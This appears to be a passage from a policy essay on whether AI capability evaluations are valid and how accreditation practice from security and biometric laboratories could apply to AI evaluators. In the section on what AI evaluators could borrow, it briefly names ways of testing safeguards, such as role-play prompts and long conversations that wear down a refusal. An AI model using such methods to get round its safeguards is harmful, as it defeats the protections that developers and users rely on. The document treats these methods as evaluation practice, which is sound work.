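Cronbach and Meehl propose stating a theory of how the quality relates to things people can observe, then testing the theory's predictions. In their example, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also agree with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but have almost no relation to the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. For the biology test, the theory would predict that higher-scoring models give novices more help in the laboratory, and that the scores do more than rank models by general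 exam ability.

Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on validity. Suppose that creativity is independent of knowledge, and that a test intended to measure creativity has a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 per cent (0.40²) of the variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also has a correlation of 0.60 with success at practical puzzles that need some creativity, at least 36 per cent is probably relevant. The share due to creativity therefore lies between 36 and 84 per cent. For a biology test, an evaluator could easily get a correlation with unrelated knowledge by giving the same models an unrelated exam. A correlation with practical success would require results from people who had used each of those models in a laboratory.

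Later theorists disagreed about how much validity should cover. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, included both the meaning of a score and the social consequences of using it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results.

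Under Borsboom's definition, the biology test could be valid for knowledge of virology, since a model that knows more should answer more questions correctly. It could not be valid for danger, because danger is not an attribute of the model alone. The same model is more dangerous with its safeguards off, or when the person using it has a laboratory and some training. Under Messick's definition, the evaluator would also have to consider the consequences of developers acting on the score, such as needlessly delaying a useful model.

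### Why laboratories rarely have this problem

A laboratory that tests water for lead does not need its own theory of lead, because chemists agree on what lead is and toxicologists have separately established that it harms people.

Laboratories do face this problem when they measure a stand-in for what the customer cares about. The Kjeldahl method, for example, estimates the protein in food by measuring nitrogen and converting the result. In 2008 it emerged that Chinese suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical rich in nitrogen, to watered-down milk. The added nitrogen made the milk appear to contain enough protein when tested. The melamine made large numbers of babies ill. The tests measured nitrogen correctly, but the conversion to protein assumed that nobody had added nitrogen from another source. Training a model on exam-style questions could inflate a biology score in a similar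 way.

A stand-in can also miss a danger. Water laboratories test for the bacterium E. coli, most strains of which are harmless, because it indicates sewage contamination. Chlorine kills E. coli easily but has little effect on the parasite Cryptosporidium, so water with no detectable E. coli can still make people ill.

Temperature is a more encouraging example. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the idea of temperature began with some objects feeling hotter than others, so touch was the first standard for judging thermometers. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch, and they also gave different observers similar readings and nearly the same reading whenever samples of the same material melted. Later, the kinetic theory of heat explained why the mercury expands. By then people trusted thermometers more than touch and no longer used touch to check them.

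Capability evaluations could improve in the same way, with expert judgement in place of touch. But people could touch as many objects as they liked, whereas evaluators can't observe many real attempts to build a weapon. Cyber evaluators have an advantage because their tasks can sample the feared behaviour directly. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser, it took little theory to connect the result with danger, since breaking into browsers is one of the things people worry about. It takes much more theory to connect a multiple-choice biology score with danger.

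### How well do benchmark designers justify their tests?

The largest study of this question is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 papers that each present a benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that did not introduce a test of language models' abilities. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and selected the final 445.

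| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the concept that the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

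The 53.4 per cent figure is generous, because a paper's evidence could be as little as an argument that its tasks resemble real work. Fewer than a third of papers made a comparison with a more realistic setting, which is closer to what Kane's extrapolation needs. Of the definitions, 47.8 per cent concerned concepts, such as harmlessness, that researchers define in conflicting or unclear ways. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

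Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, the school mathematics set that three government institutes used in their joint test. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but its designers also presented it as a way to probe reasoning, a broader claim that needs more support. The tasks and scores are the same for both claims, so validity depends on what the scores are used to claim.

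Most papers had only one main reviewer. On the 46 that the team reviewed twice, agreement between reviewers averaged a kappa of only 0.52, so the percentages are approximate. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the private evaluations that developers and government institutes use for dangerous capabilities, which may be better or worse.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested validity directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. The results often did not fit this pattern. Benchmarks labelled as tests of knowledge agreed with tests of reasoning about as well as they agreed with one another, and benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias, often agreed only weakly.

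In one analysis, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes a question that says Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy scores agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

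These results do not prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several unrelated parts, in which case weak agreement is expected. Strong agreement between knowledge and reasoning may also come from a general ability that helps a model with everything. A high score on the biology test might therefore mostly reflect a strong model overall, which would still be some reason for concern but would provide little information about biology in particular. The study covers only single-turn questions, so it may not apply to multi-step agent evaluations.

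### A test of the tests: 153 novices in a laboratory

The most direct check on biology benchmarks so far is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 76 had the internet without AI tools, and 77 had the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The researchers chose these models because they scored highly on biology benchmarks, including a test of virology troubleshooting.

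Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was finishing a core sequence of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models finished it (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without them, or raised it to more than 2.5 times that level.

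Other results favoured the models slightly. In the cell-growing stage, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the stages. It estimated that models raised success on a typical stage by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

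Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate, it would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part. The trial is therefore not good evidence that the models were useless.

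The study by Hong and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that a high benchmark score means a large increase in what novices can do. The models did well on the benchmarks, yet few of the people who used them finished. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly, since they had only four hours of training and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture. The models themselves also often gave wrong DNA sequences during the assembly stage. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

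The second explanation is again the elicitation gap, because the users were novices and a skilled user might have got much more from the same models. The result also applies to models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores help novices more, because all the models it used were strong. That would require several groups, each using a model with a different benchmark score. If people with the higher-scoring models did no better, the benchmark would be a poor guide to how much a model helps novices. Medicine has good reason to test its surrogate measures in this way. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent deaths, but a large trial found that more patients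 died on the drugs than on a placebo.

A trial like this is too slow to run before every release. The last session of this one was in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. But a new trial every year or two could show how much weight the cheaper tests deserve. The trial would still be only a stand-in for real-world danger. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some of the stages. As Cronbach and Meehl noted about psychiatrists' ratings, the outside measure used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test.

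### Who has to show that the test is valid?

ISO/IEC 17025 arguably already makes the evaluator responsible for showing that a test measures danger, because a method is valid only for a particular use. If the intended use is to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the evaluator would have to show that the test is adequate for that.

This reading is reasonable, but an evaluator can easily avoid the duty by defining the intended use narrowly. The invented evaluator could say that its method estimates the share of virology questions that a model answers correctly, and its evidence would be complete. A water laboratory similarly validates a method for measuring lead, not harm to children. The standard therefore requires evidence only for what the evaluator claims. If the report then describes the model as a low biological risk, the evaluator has claimed more than it validated.

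Another view is that evaluators should use psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, instead of metrology. Its methods do address this question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for how much a question demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model rated more than 16,000 questions on these scales. Many benchmarks did not cover the full range of the ability they were meant to test, or also required other abilities. The scales also predicted fairly well whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar questions. To simplify, a model at level 2 in some ability should fail a question that requires level 4, and comparing the model's levels with the question's shows which ability fell short.

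Applying psychometrics to AI has its own difficulties. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), who support the approach, acknowledge in their review *Large language model psychometrics* that a concept such as personality may not mean the same thing in a model as in a person. They add that models' sensitivity to prompts weakens the assumption that traits are stable. These objections matter less for tests of virology knowledge than for tests of personality. The larger problem is that psychometrics can show that a test measures knowledge of virology but not that this knowledge helps a novice, which has to be tested in a trial with people.

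Psychometricians also need the laboratory checks, because a comparison of benchmarks is unreliable if the underlying measurements are faulty. Desai and colleagues had to leave out 8 of their 56 benchmarks. In four, the strongest models scored hardly better than the middling ones, and in the other four, the required answer format appeared to distort the rankings. Checks on working range and selectivity are designed to find such faults.

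The remaining view is that whoever sets the threshold must show that the test is relevant, while the evaluator only measures. Cizek supports a similar division in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. He thinks the word "validity" has covered both evidence for what a score means and evidence for using it in a particular way, which he considers incompatible concerns. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, instead defends the definition in the American standards for educational and psychological testing, which treats interpretation and use as one idea.

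Cizek's division suits AI evaluators better, since they seldom know who will use a score or for what. But it works only if the threshold is defined by a specific test. OpenAI chose both the sets of biology questions and the scores that count as thresholds, so the company should have to show that they indicate danger. Its Critical level for cybersecurity is a description in words, so someone has to choose tasks to represent it. Whoever chooses them, whether at the developer or at an outside evaluator, should justify the choice.

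Cronbach and Meehl's rule for test users leads to the same result. A user who rejects the author's theory of what a test measures "must validate the test for himself". If the invented evaluator claims only to measure knowledge of virology, a regulator who interprets the score as a measure of danger has to find the evidence for that interpretation.

When the duty is divided, each party may assume the other has done the work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to justify their choice of tasks and to consider whether a test measures the intended concept. It also warns that automatic grading can push them towards whatever a machine can easily score. But its guide excludes studies of how much AI helps people, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still have no evidence for the extrapolation in Kane's scheme.

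Keeping tasks secret adds to the risk, because a regulator cannot judge whether they are relevant to danger without seeing them. The evaluator would have to show the regulator the tasks in confidence and explain why it chose them. The evaluator's report could also state which of Kane's inferences the evidence covers. For the biology test these would be scoring and generalisation, so a developer that took the 84 per cent as a sign that the model could help with weapons would need further evidence.

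## How do accreditors handle security and biometric testing?

Laboratories that test the security of computer products have no certified reference standard to test against, and the attackers they imitate keep finding new methods. Laboratories that try to fool face and fingerprint readers have the same two problems. Accreditation bodies still accredit both kinds of laboratory to ISO/IEC 17025, so they have had to decide what calibration, traceability and validation mean without such a standard.

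Accreditors have worked longest with the Common Criteria, a catalogue of security requirements for computer products. The governments of the United States, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom sponsored it. The maker of a firewall, for example, writes a security target, a document that lists the threats the firewall should resist and the functions that resist them. A laboratory checks the documents, tests the functions and tries to break in. It gives a verdict on each step, and a certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate. By 2013, agencies from the United States and 25 other economies had signed an arrangement to accept one another's certified products.

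### What replaces calibration

NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme, has adapted the general rules for laboratories to this work. *NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* (Leaman, 2014) sets out the adapted rules, which follow the clause numbers of an older edition of ISO/IEC 17025. The table compares them with the lead test.

| Requirement | Lead in tap water | Common Criteria evaluation |
|---|---|---|
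| Calibration | Compare the instrument's readings with certified solutions | Check that each test tool is correct and suitable |
| Traceability | Document a chain of calibrations back to the SI | Link each activity to a Common Criteria requirement and a step in the published methodology |
| Method | Use a published method or validate one's own | Use the published methodology, with extra steps for the type of product |
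| Measurement uncertainty | State an interval | Nothing beyond the general rules |
| Proficiency testing | Measure the same sample as many other laboratories | Complete a real evaluation under supervision |

The calibration rule is a reasonable substitute. The laboratory has to study each tool separately from the product to make sure the tool tests what it is supposed to and does not alter the product. For example, a technician could set up open connections on a computer, run a network scanner on it, and check whether the scanner finds them all. The technician knows the right answer in advance, as with a certified solution.

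The traceability rule is much weaker than the original. A link to a requirement shows that a test was relevant, but not that its result was correct. A team can tie every firewall test to a numbered requirement and still miss a flaw that lets an attacker in.

The supervised evaluation is the main check on the laboratory's judgement. A new laboratory finds a manufacturer willing to submit a product. NIAP, the partnership that runs the US certification scheme, decides whether the product is suitable and assigns two experts to follow the work. NVLAP grants accreditation only if the laboratory reached accurate verdicts, its staff understood what they were doing, and its records contain enough evidence for an outsider to see what the evaluators did at each step and agree with the verdict. Because the laboratory might not get its accreditation, NIAP makes sure that the first manufacturer can take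 the results to another laboratory. The laboratory has to complete another supervised evaluation at least every two years.

"Accurate" here means that NIAP's experts agree with the verdicts, since nobody knows every flaw in a commercial product. A laboratory that misses a flaw can still pass if the experts miss it too. A product with planted flaws would be a stricter test.

The rules about staff make up for some of this. NVLAP requires a yearly review of each evaluator, including direct observation, for every method the evaluator is allowed to use. The laboratory must report changes in key staff within 30 days, and losing key people can lead to immediate suspension. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2021), a specification that adds requirements for security laboratories to the 2017 text of ISO/IEC 17025, includes a similar yearly review. It also covers traceability,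 partly in a non-binding annex.

Laboratories handle inventive attackers by limiting what they claim. The Common Criteria methodology rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. A certificate covers attackers up to a stated level. The laboratory tries the attacks that such people could carry out, but does not estimate how many flaws it missed.

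The European Union bases its certification scheme, the EUCC, on the Common Criteria. Because ISO/IEC 17025 is general, *Accreditation of ITSEFs for EUCC* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, interprets it for the scheme's laboratories, which are called evaluation facilities. The document applies to accreditations that national bodies issue or review after 8 July 2025. According to Blot's *Accreditation of ITSEFs and CBs for the EUCC Scheme* (2024), the bodies that test and certify products must operate independently of each other. To evaluate products at the "high" assurance level, a laboratory also needs authorisation, which has further competence requirements. Laboratories have much less freedom than under a flexible scope, because a laboratory that wants to depart from one of the scheme's technical documents must justify this to the national cybersecurity authority, and no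 certificate can be issued until the authority decides.

Under the EUCC scheme, a laboratory's competence depends on the type of product. In her slides *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents*, Porres (2024), a member of Spain's accreditation body, tells assessors to list in their report the technologies and evaluation techniques in which a laboratory has proven its competence. She also suggests using experts whom the cybersecurity authority accepts too, so that a laboratory does not have to prove the same thing twice.

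### Which standard suits a judgement?

ISO/IEC 17025 is one of several standards for organisations that check things on behalf of others. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. They differ in what the customer receives:

| Standard | What the customer receives | Possible equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | A result from a defined test | The success rate on 50 named tasks |
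| ISO/IEC 17020 | A finding about whether something meets requirements, which may rest on professional judgement | Experts' finding on whether a model could replace rare weapons specialists |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | A certificate, which someone who did not do the evaluation decides to grant, often with later surveillance | A certificate that a model and its safeguards meet a regulator's requirements |

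Security work includes all three kinds of activity, and accreditors have disagreed about where it belongs. One national accreditation body received an application from an organisation that simulates cyber-attacks on industrial control systems, and asked whether to use ISO/IEC 17025 or ISO/IEC 17020. European Accreditation's *Question on Choice appropriate standard for accreditation* answers by citing a 2022 resolution about the EUCC. The resolution names ISO/IEC 17065 as the most suitable standard for the scheme's evaluations, site audits and surveillance. It still accepts them under ISO/IEC 17025, because laboratories had done this work for many years with the acceptance of two international recognition arrangements and everyone involved. It also asks ENISA to move the activities that do not fit to certification bodies, and recommends a five-year transition.

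The resolution does not mention ISO/IEC 17020, so it answers a somewhat different question from the one the accreditation body asked. It also relies more on past practice than on fit. Auditing the building where a manufacturer writes its software is not testing in the ordinary sense, even if it has been treated that way for years. If the five years began with the resolution, they end in 2027. The scheme has not settled these matters yet. European Accreditation reports that after two years of the EUCC, accreditation bodies still have problems accrediting evaluation facilities and defining their scopes, and that ENISA is updating its requirements.

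AI evaluators lack decades of accepted practice, so an accreditation body would have more reason to sort their work by type from the start. Running a fixed set of tasks would fit ISO/IEC 17025. A week of open-ended probing by experts, who then judge whether a model meets a threshold written in words, looks more like inspection. Moving that work to ISO/IEC 17020 would describe more accurately what the customer is getting, though it would not make the experts' judgement more reliable. Evaluators could not avoid method validation by using ISO/IEC 17065, because a certification body that does its own testing has to meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025.

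Some security firms use schemes outside this system. CREST, a non-profit body that represents the cybersecurity industry, launched an accreditation in July 2026 for penetration testers who use AI, and Professional Security reports that ten firms now hold it. In August, CREST released another for the security testing of AI systems. CREST assesses firms against its own requirements, so its accreditation is not recognition by a national body that other accreditation bodies evaluate. The July requirements concern the responsible, secure and appropriate use of AI. Meeting them is useful to customers worried about how a firm handles their data, but it is not evidence that the firm finds flaws.

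### From 40 inconclusive verdicts to two

Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 does not guarantee that a security laboratory has solved these problems. *A Digitalized Quality-Management Framework and Automation-Ready Compliance Architecture for Cybersecurity Testing Laboratories* (Gatri et al., 2026) is a study of one accredited laboratory in Tunisia that Gatri founded. Assessors found in 2025 that the laboratory was using the normalised error, which divides a difference by its uncertainty, to judge results that were only pass or fail. It had compared its verdicts with those of one other laboratory but had no plan for further comparisons. Its report template referred to uncertainty estimates that did not apply, and its customers were in effect declaring their own compliance on checklists. The assessors classed all the findings as minor.

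The study's main data come from an assessment against a European standard for the security of connected consumer devices. Of the 68 groups of requirements, 41 applied. The laboratory's reviewers then went through the draft verdicts, using explicit decision rules and tracing each verdict to its evidence:

| Verdict | Draft | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 38 |
| Fail | 1 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 40 | 2 |

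Thirty-seven inconclusive verdicts became passes and one became a fail. The single fail in the draft became a pass.

The change could mean that the laboratory had better evidence or that it had become easier to satisfy. Some details suggest better evidence. Reviewers asked for clarification on 12 requirements, and the final notes cite specific documents or recordings for 10 of them. The reviewers left two verdicts inconclusive because the evidence still had gaps. Reviewers who only wanted more passes would also have been unlikely to add a fail. The new fail concerned a mandatory requirement that the draft had wrongly treated as one the manufacturer did not claim to meet.

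But Gatri and colleagues also write that the review worked by resolving ambiguity "rather than by adding tests". At least 25 of the 37 new passes had no request for clarification, and the published figures do not show what settled them. The draft, in which 40 of 41 verdicts were inconclusive, may also have been unfinished, in which case the comparison shows little about the old rules. The study measures progress by the share of applicable requirements with an inconclusive verdict, which fell from 98 to 5 per cent, but that share would be zero if a laboratory passed every product without examining it.

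Most likely, much of the work was supplying paperwork that the draft lacked, and nobody knows whether the 38 passes are correct. The paper claims no predictive validity and leaves open for later studies whether fewer inconclusive verdicts go with fewer missed vulnerabilities. A second laboratory could judge the same evidence without seeing the first laboratory's verdicts. The first laboratory could also apply its new rules to the evidence it had at the draft stage, which would separate the effect of the rules from that of the added documents.

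AI evaluators will face the same temptation, because a customer who pays for a verdict does not want an inconclusive result. METR resisted it by declining to treat any of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol as robust.

### Photographs, masks and attacks nobody tried

A presentation attack is an attempt to fool a face or fingerprint reader with a forgery, such as a photograph, a mask or a gelatine finger. ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether a reader detects these attacks. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that COFRAC, the French accreditation body, has accredited CLR Labs for such tests on faces and fingerprints. The company says it is the first biometric laboratory in Europe to receive this accreditation from a European body.

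The laboratory makes or buys the forgeries itself, so it knows that every one is an attack. It presents them to the reader, counts how many the reader accepts, and reports an error rate for each type of forgery. Suppose a laboratory gets these results:

| Type of attack | Attempts | Accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a phone | 100 | 2 | 2% |
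| Paper mask | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Silicone mask | 100 | 25 | 25% |

For security, the highest rate matters most, because an impostor who can get a silicone mask will wear one and will succeed a quarter of the time. The overall rate of 28 out of 400, or 7 per cent, is of little use. The laboratory could lower it to about 3 per cent by trying 500 more photographs, without changing the reader. The laboratory separately reports how often the reader turns away genuine users, since a reader that rejected everybody would stop every attack.

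Each rate applies only to the forgeries the laboratory used. No acceptances in 100 attempts with printed photographs puts the upper bound on their acceptance rate at about 3 per cent, but photographs from a better printer might be accepted more often. The table gives no information about resin masks, which the laboratory did not try.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a fabricated video straight into the software, so a system that rejects every mask could still accept the video. CLR Labs tests for injection under a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, and its accreditation lists both documents, along with others for how well a system recognises faces. A customer who reads the scope can therefore see which kinds of attack the laboratory is competent to test, but someone who sees only the word "accredited" could easily assume the accreditation covers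 them all.

### What AI evaluators could borrow

Reporting by type of attack would work for tests of a model's safeguards with almost no changes. An evaluator could try role-play prompts, requests in code and long conversations that wear down a refusal, then list the success rate of each, highest first. It could report capability evaluations similarly, giving one score for each elicitation method it tried and making no claim about methods it did not try. ARC Prize already does something close to this by reporting separate scores for two harnesses.

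AI evaluators have few control models, which is an important difference from biometric testing. A biometric laboratory knows when it is presenting a mask, so every mask is a positive control. AI evaluators are more like Common Criteria laboratories, which do not know which flaws a product contains.

Limiting the claim to a certain kind of attacker is therefore the more useful precedent. For an AI evaluator, the attacker might be the two engineers with four weeks and $50,000 from the earlier example. Security laboratories have a published scale for rating an attacker's effort. AI evaluators would have to agree on their own scale and revise it whenever a new technique reduced the effort needed for elicitation.

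A supervised first evaluation would also work for AI capability evaluations if there were a body to supervise it. NIAP approves the product, follows the work and issues rulings on how to interpret the requirements. No certification body does this for capability evaluations. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI have the expertise, but they also run evaluations themselves, and the EU's cybersecurity rules keep testing and certification separate. A supervisor would also need published criteria to check the work against. A Common Criteria laboratory can link each test to a numbered requirement, but an AI evaluator would often have only a developer's short description of a danger level.

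Applied to AI, the independence rules for security laboratories would exclude developers' own evaluation teams, which have the most access to the models and often the most skill in eliciting their abilities. ISO/IEC 17025 allows a company to have its own accredited laboratory, but ISO's specification for security laboratories bars evaluators who belong to the organisation that developed the product. Evaluators also cannot test a product they have advised on. Outside evaluators can still work with a manufacturer's secrets, as Common Criteria laboratories do. These laboratories keep customers' products on separate systems, isolate their test networks, name a person responsible for security, and leave confidential material such as source code out of reports where necessary. A developer that refuses an outside evaluator deeper access for fear of leaks could ask for the same protections.

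The rule on key staff may matter more for AI evaluators than for anyone else. If the two people in an organisation who know how to get the best out of a new model both leave, the scores it measures may drop without anyone noticing, even though its harness and written procedures are unchanged. Under NVLAP's approach, their departure would be a reason to review the accreditation.

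## What could an assessor check in an AI evaluator today?

No accreditation body appears to have accredited an evaluator of frontier AI capabilities to ISO/IEC 17025 by late 2026. National accreditation bodies already accredit security laboratories, which, like AI evaluators, have no certified reference. But these bodies have no criteria written for capability evaluations and few assessors who know the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the gap when it says that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist.

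According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited the testing company DEKRA to assess biometric AI systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or claim to recognise their emotions. This is the nearest existing accreditation to one for capability evaluation. However, DEKRA checks whether a product meets requirements, while a capability evaluator has to find out what a model can do, usually with no agreed requirement to compare it with.

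### What the new laws require of methods

Several American states passed laws on outside checks of AI in 2026. These laws have more rules about who may do the checking than about how to do it.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September. It lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an applicant to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. The state agency in charge must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. The law does not require the applicant to validate its methods or estimate their uncertainty. The agency could add such requirements to its detailed criteria, which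 it must publish by 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Only an "AI auditor" can receive the designation, and the law defines an AI auditor as someone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Read literally, this definition may exclude capability evaluators that only measure what models can do.

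The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. Selling or conducting such audits without registering will be illegal from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must file an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and describe the limitations of each audit, according to Mondaq. An earlier version of the bill, published in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405*, also required documents to support any claim about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of an auditor's protocols. This requirement is close to method validation, but Mondaq's summary of the enacted law does not mention it.

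From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law, SB 315, and to assess their internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the comparable laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use third parties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the Illinois requirements that auditors have "demonstrated competence" and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has written an equivalent for measuring whether a model can break into a network. An auditor could probably satisfy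 the law by confirming that a developer ran the evaluations it had promised, without examining whether those evaluations worked.

California may go further. In recommendations published on 18 November, a group of four experts that Newsom convened in September called on the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group also wants the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise. These proposals would need new legislation, and the state would need a way to measure technical expertise before it could revoke a licence for lack of it.

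The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require assessments of very large developers every six months. Kalkar and colleagues note that it would also ask CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. If the bill passed, evaluators would have something closer to the published methods that chemists use.

### Three terms in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In ordinary scientific use, a result has internal validity if it is right for the setting the researchers tested, and external validity if it also holds in other settings. It is reproducible if another team with the same materials gets the same result.

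Suppose the invented cyber evaluator reports a score of 30 per cent. The score would lack internal validity if a third of the successes came from a leaked solution file. It would lack external validity if success on small web applications poorly predicted success in attacking company networks. It would not be reproducible if a second team using the same files got 20 per cent.

An accreditation assessment would cover most of the requirements for internal validity and reproducibility, because ISO/IEC 17025 has requirements on validated methods, uncertainty and comparison between laboratories. The standard doesn't require an evaluator that claims only a success rate on listed tasks to show external validity, so an evaluator could qualify for accreditation and still not produce everything a developer needs under the code. The three terms also have no set limits on error, so two evaluators could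 both claim reproducibility when one means agreement within 2 points and the other within 10.

### What BSI and the UK roadmap cover

BSI, the British standards body, launched three AI assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. One of them tests applications built on large language models, such as chatbots, summarisers and systems that look up documents before they answer. BSI measures qualities such as correctness, factual consistency and toxicity in the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards. This sensibly defines the item under test, which evaluators of frontier models often leave vague. The scheme helps a company decide whether its application is good enough to use, but it does not look for dangerous capabilities in the underlying model.

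The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers the whole AI assurance market, which it estimated at more than 524 companies and about £1 billion in 2024. It treats third-party firms as a small part of that market and explores ways to support their quality. The government that published it has since left office. A customer could not learn from either the scheme or the roadmap whether an evaluator can measure how well a frontier model finds software flaws.

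### Two days with an invented evaluator

An accreditation body could examine such an evaluator without new laws. Suppose the invented cyber evaluator applies for accreditation to measure success rates on a named list of tasks. Its latest report gives a model a success rate of 30 per cent, from 150 successes in 500 attempts across 50 tasks. The report specifies version 1.4 of the harness, no safeguards and a budget of two million tokens per attempt.

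The accreditation body sends two assessors, one who knows ISO/IEC 17025 well and one who has run AI evaluations for a different organisation. They choose which score to examine, because the evaluator would pick its tidiest one. The table shows their plan.

| Check | When | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a model that the assessors know | Sent six weeks ahead, discussed on day 2 | A model from the assessors, and computers at the evaluator that can run it |
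| Trace of one score | Day 1, morning | Logs, code history and the developer's invoices |
| Rerun of a sample | Day 1, running overnight | The same model version, still available from the developer |
| Transcripts of failures | Day 1, afternoon | Full transcripts, probably under a confidentiality agreement |
| Elicitation log | Day 2, morning | Dated history of every prompt and setting |
| Interviews | Day 2, midday | Staff, one at a time, without their managers |
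| Claims in the report | Day 2, afternoon | Drafts, and the contract with the developer |

### From the score back to the logs

The assessors ask for the record behind each of the 500 attempts and find 512 records. Staff had repeated 12 attempts after a server crashed. The assessors need to know whether staff repeated every attempt that the crash affected or only the failed ones. The logs also show that 40 attempts ran on version 1.3 of the harness, which the report does not mention. The evaluator has to either show that the two versions handle those tasks the same way or rerun the 40 attempts.

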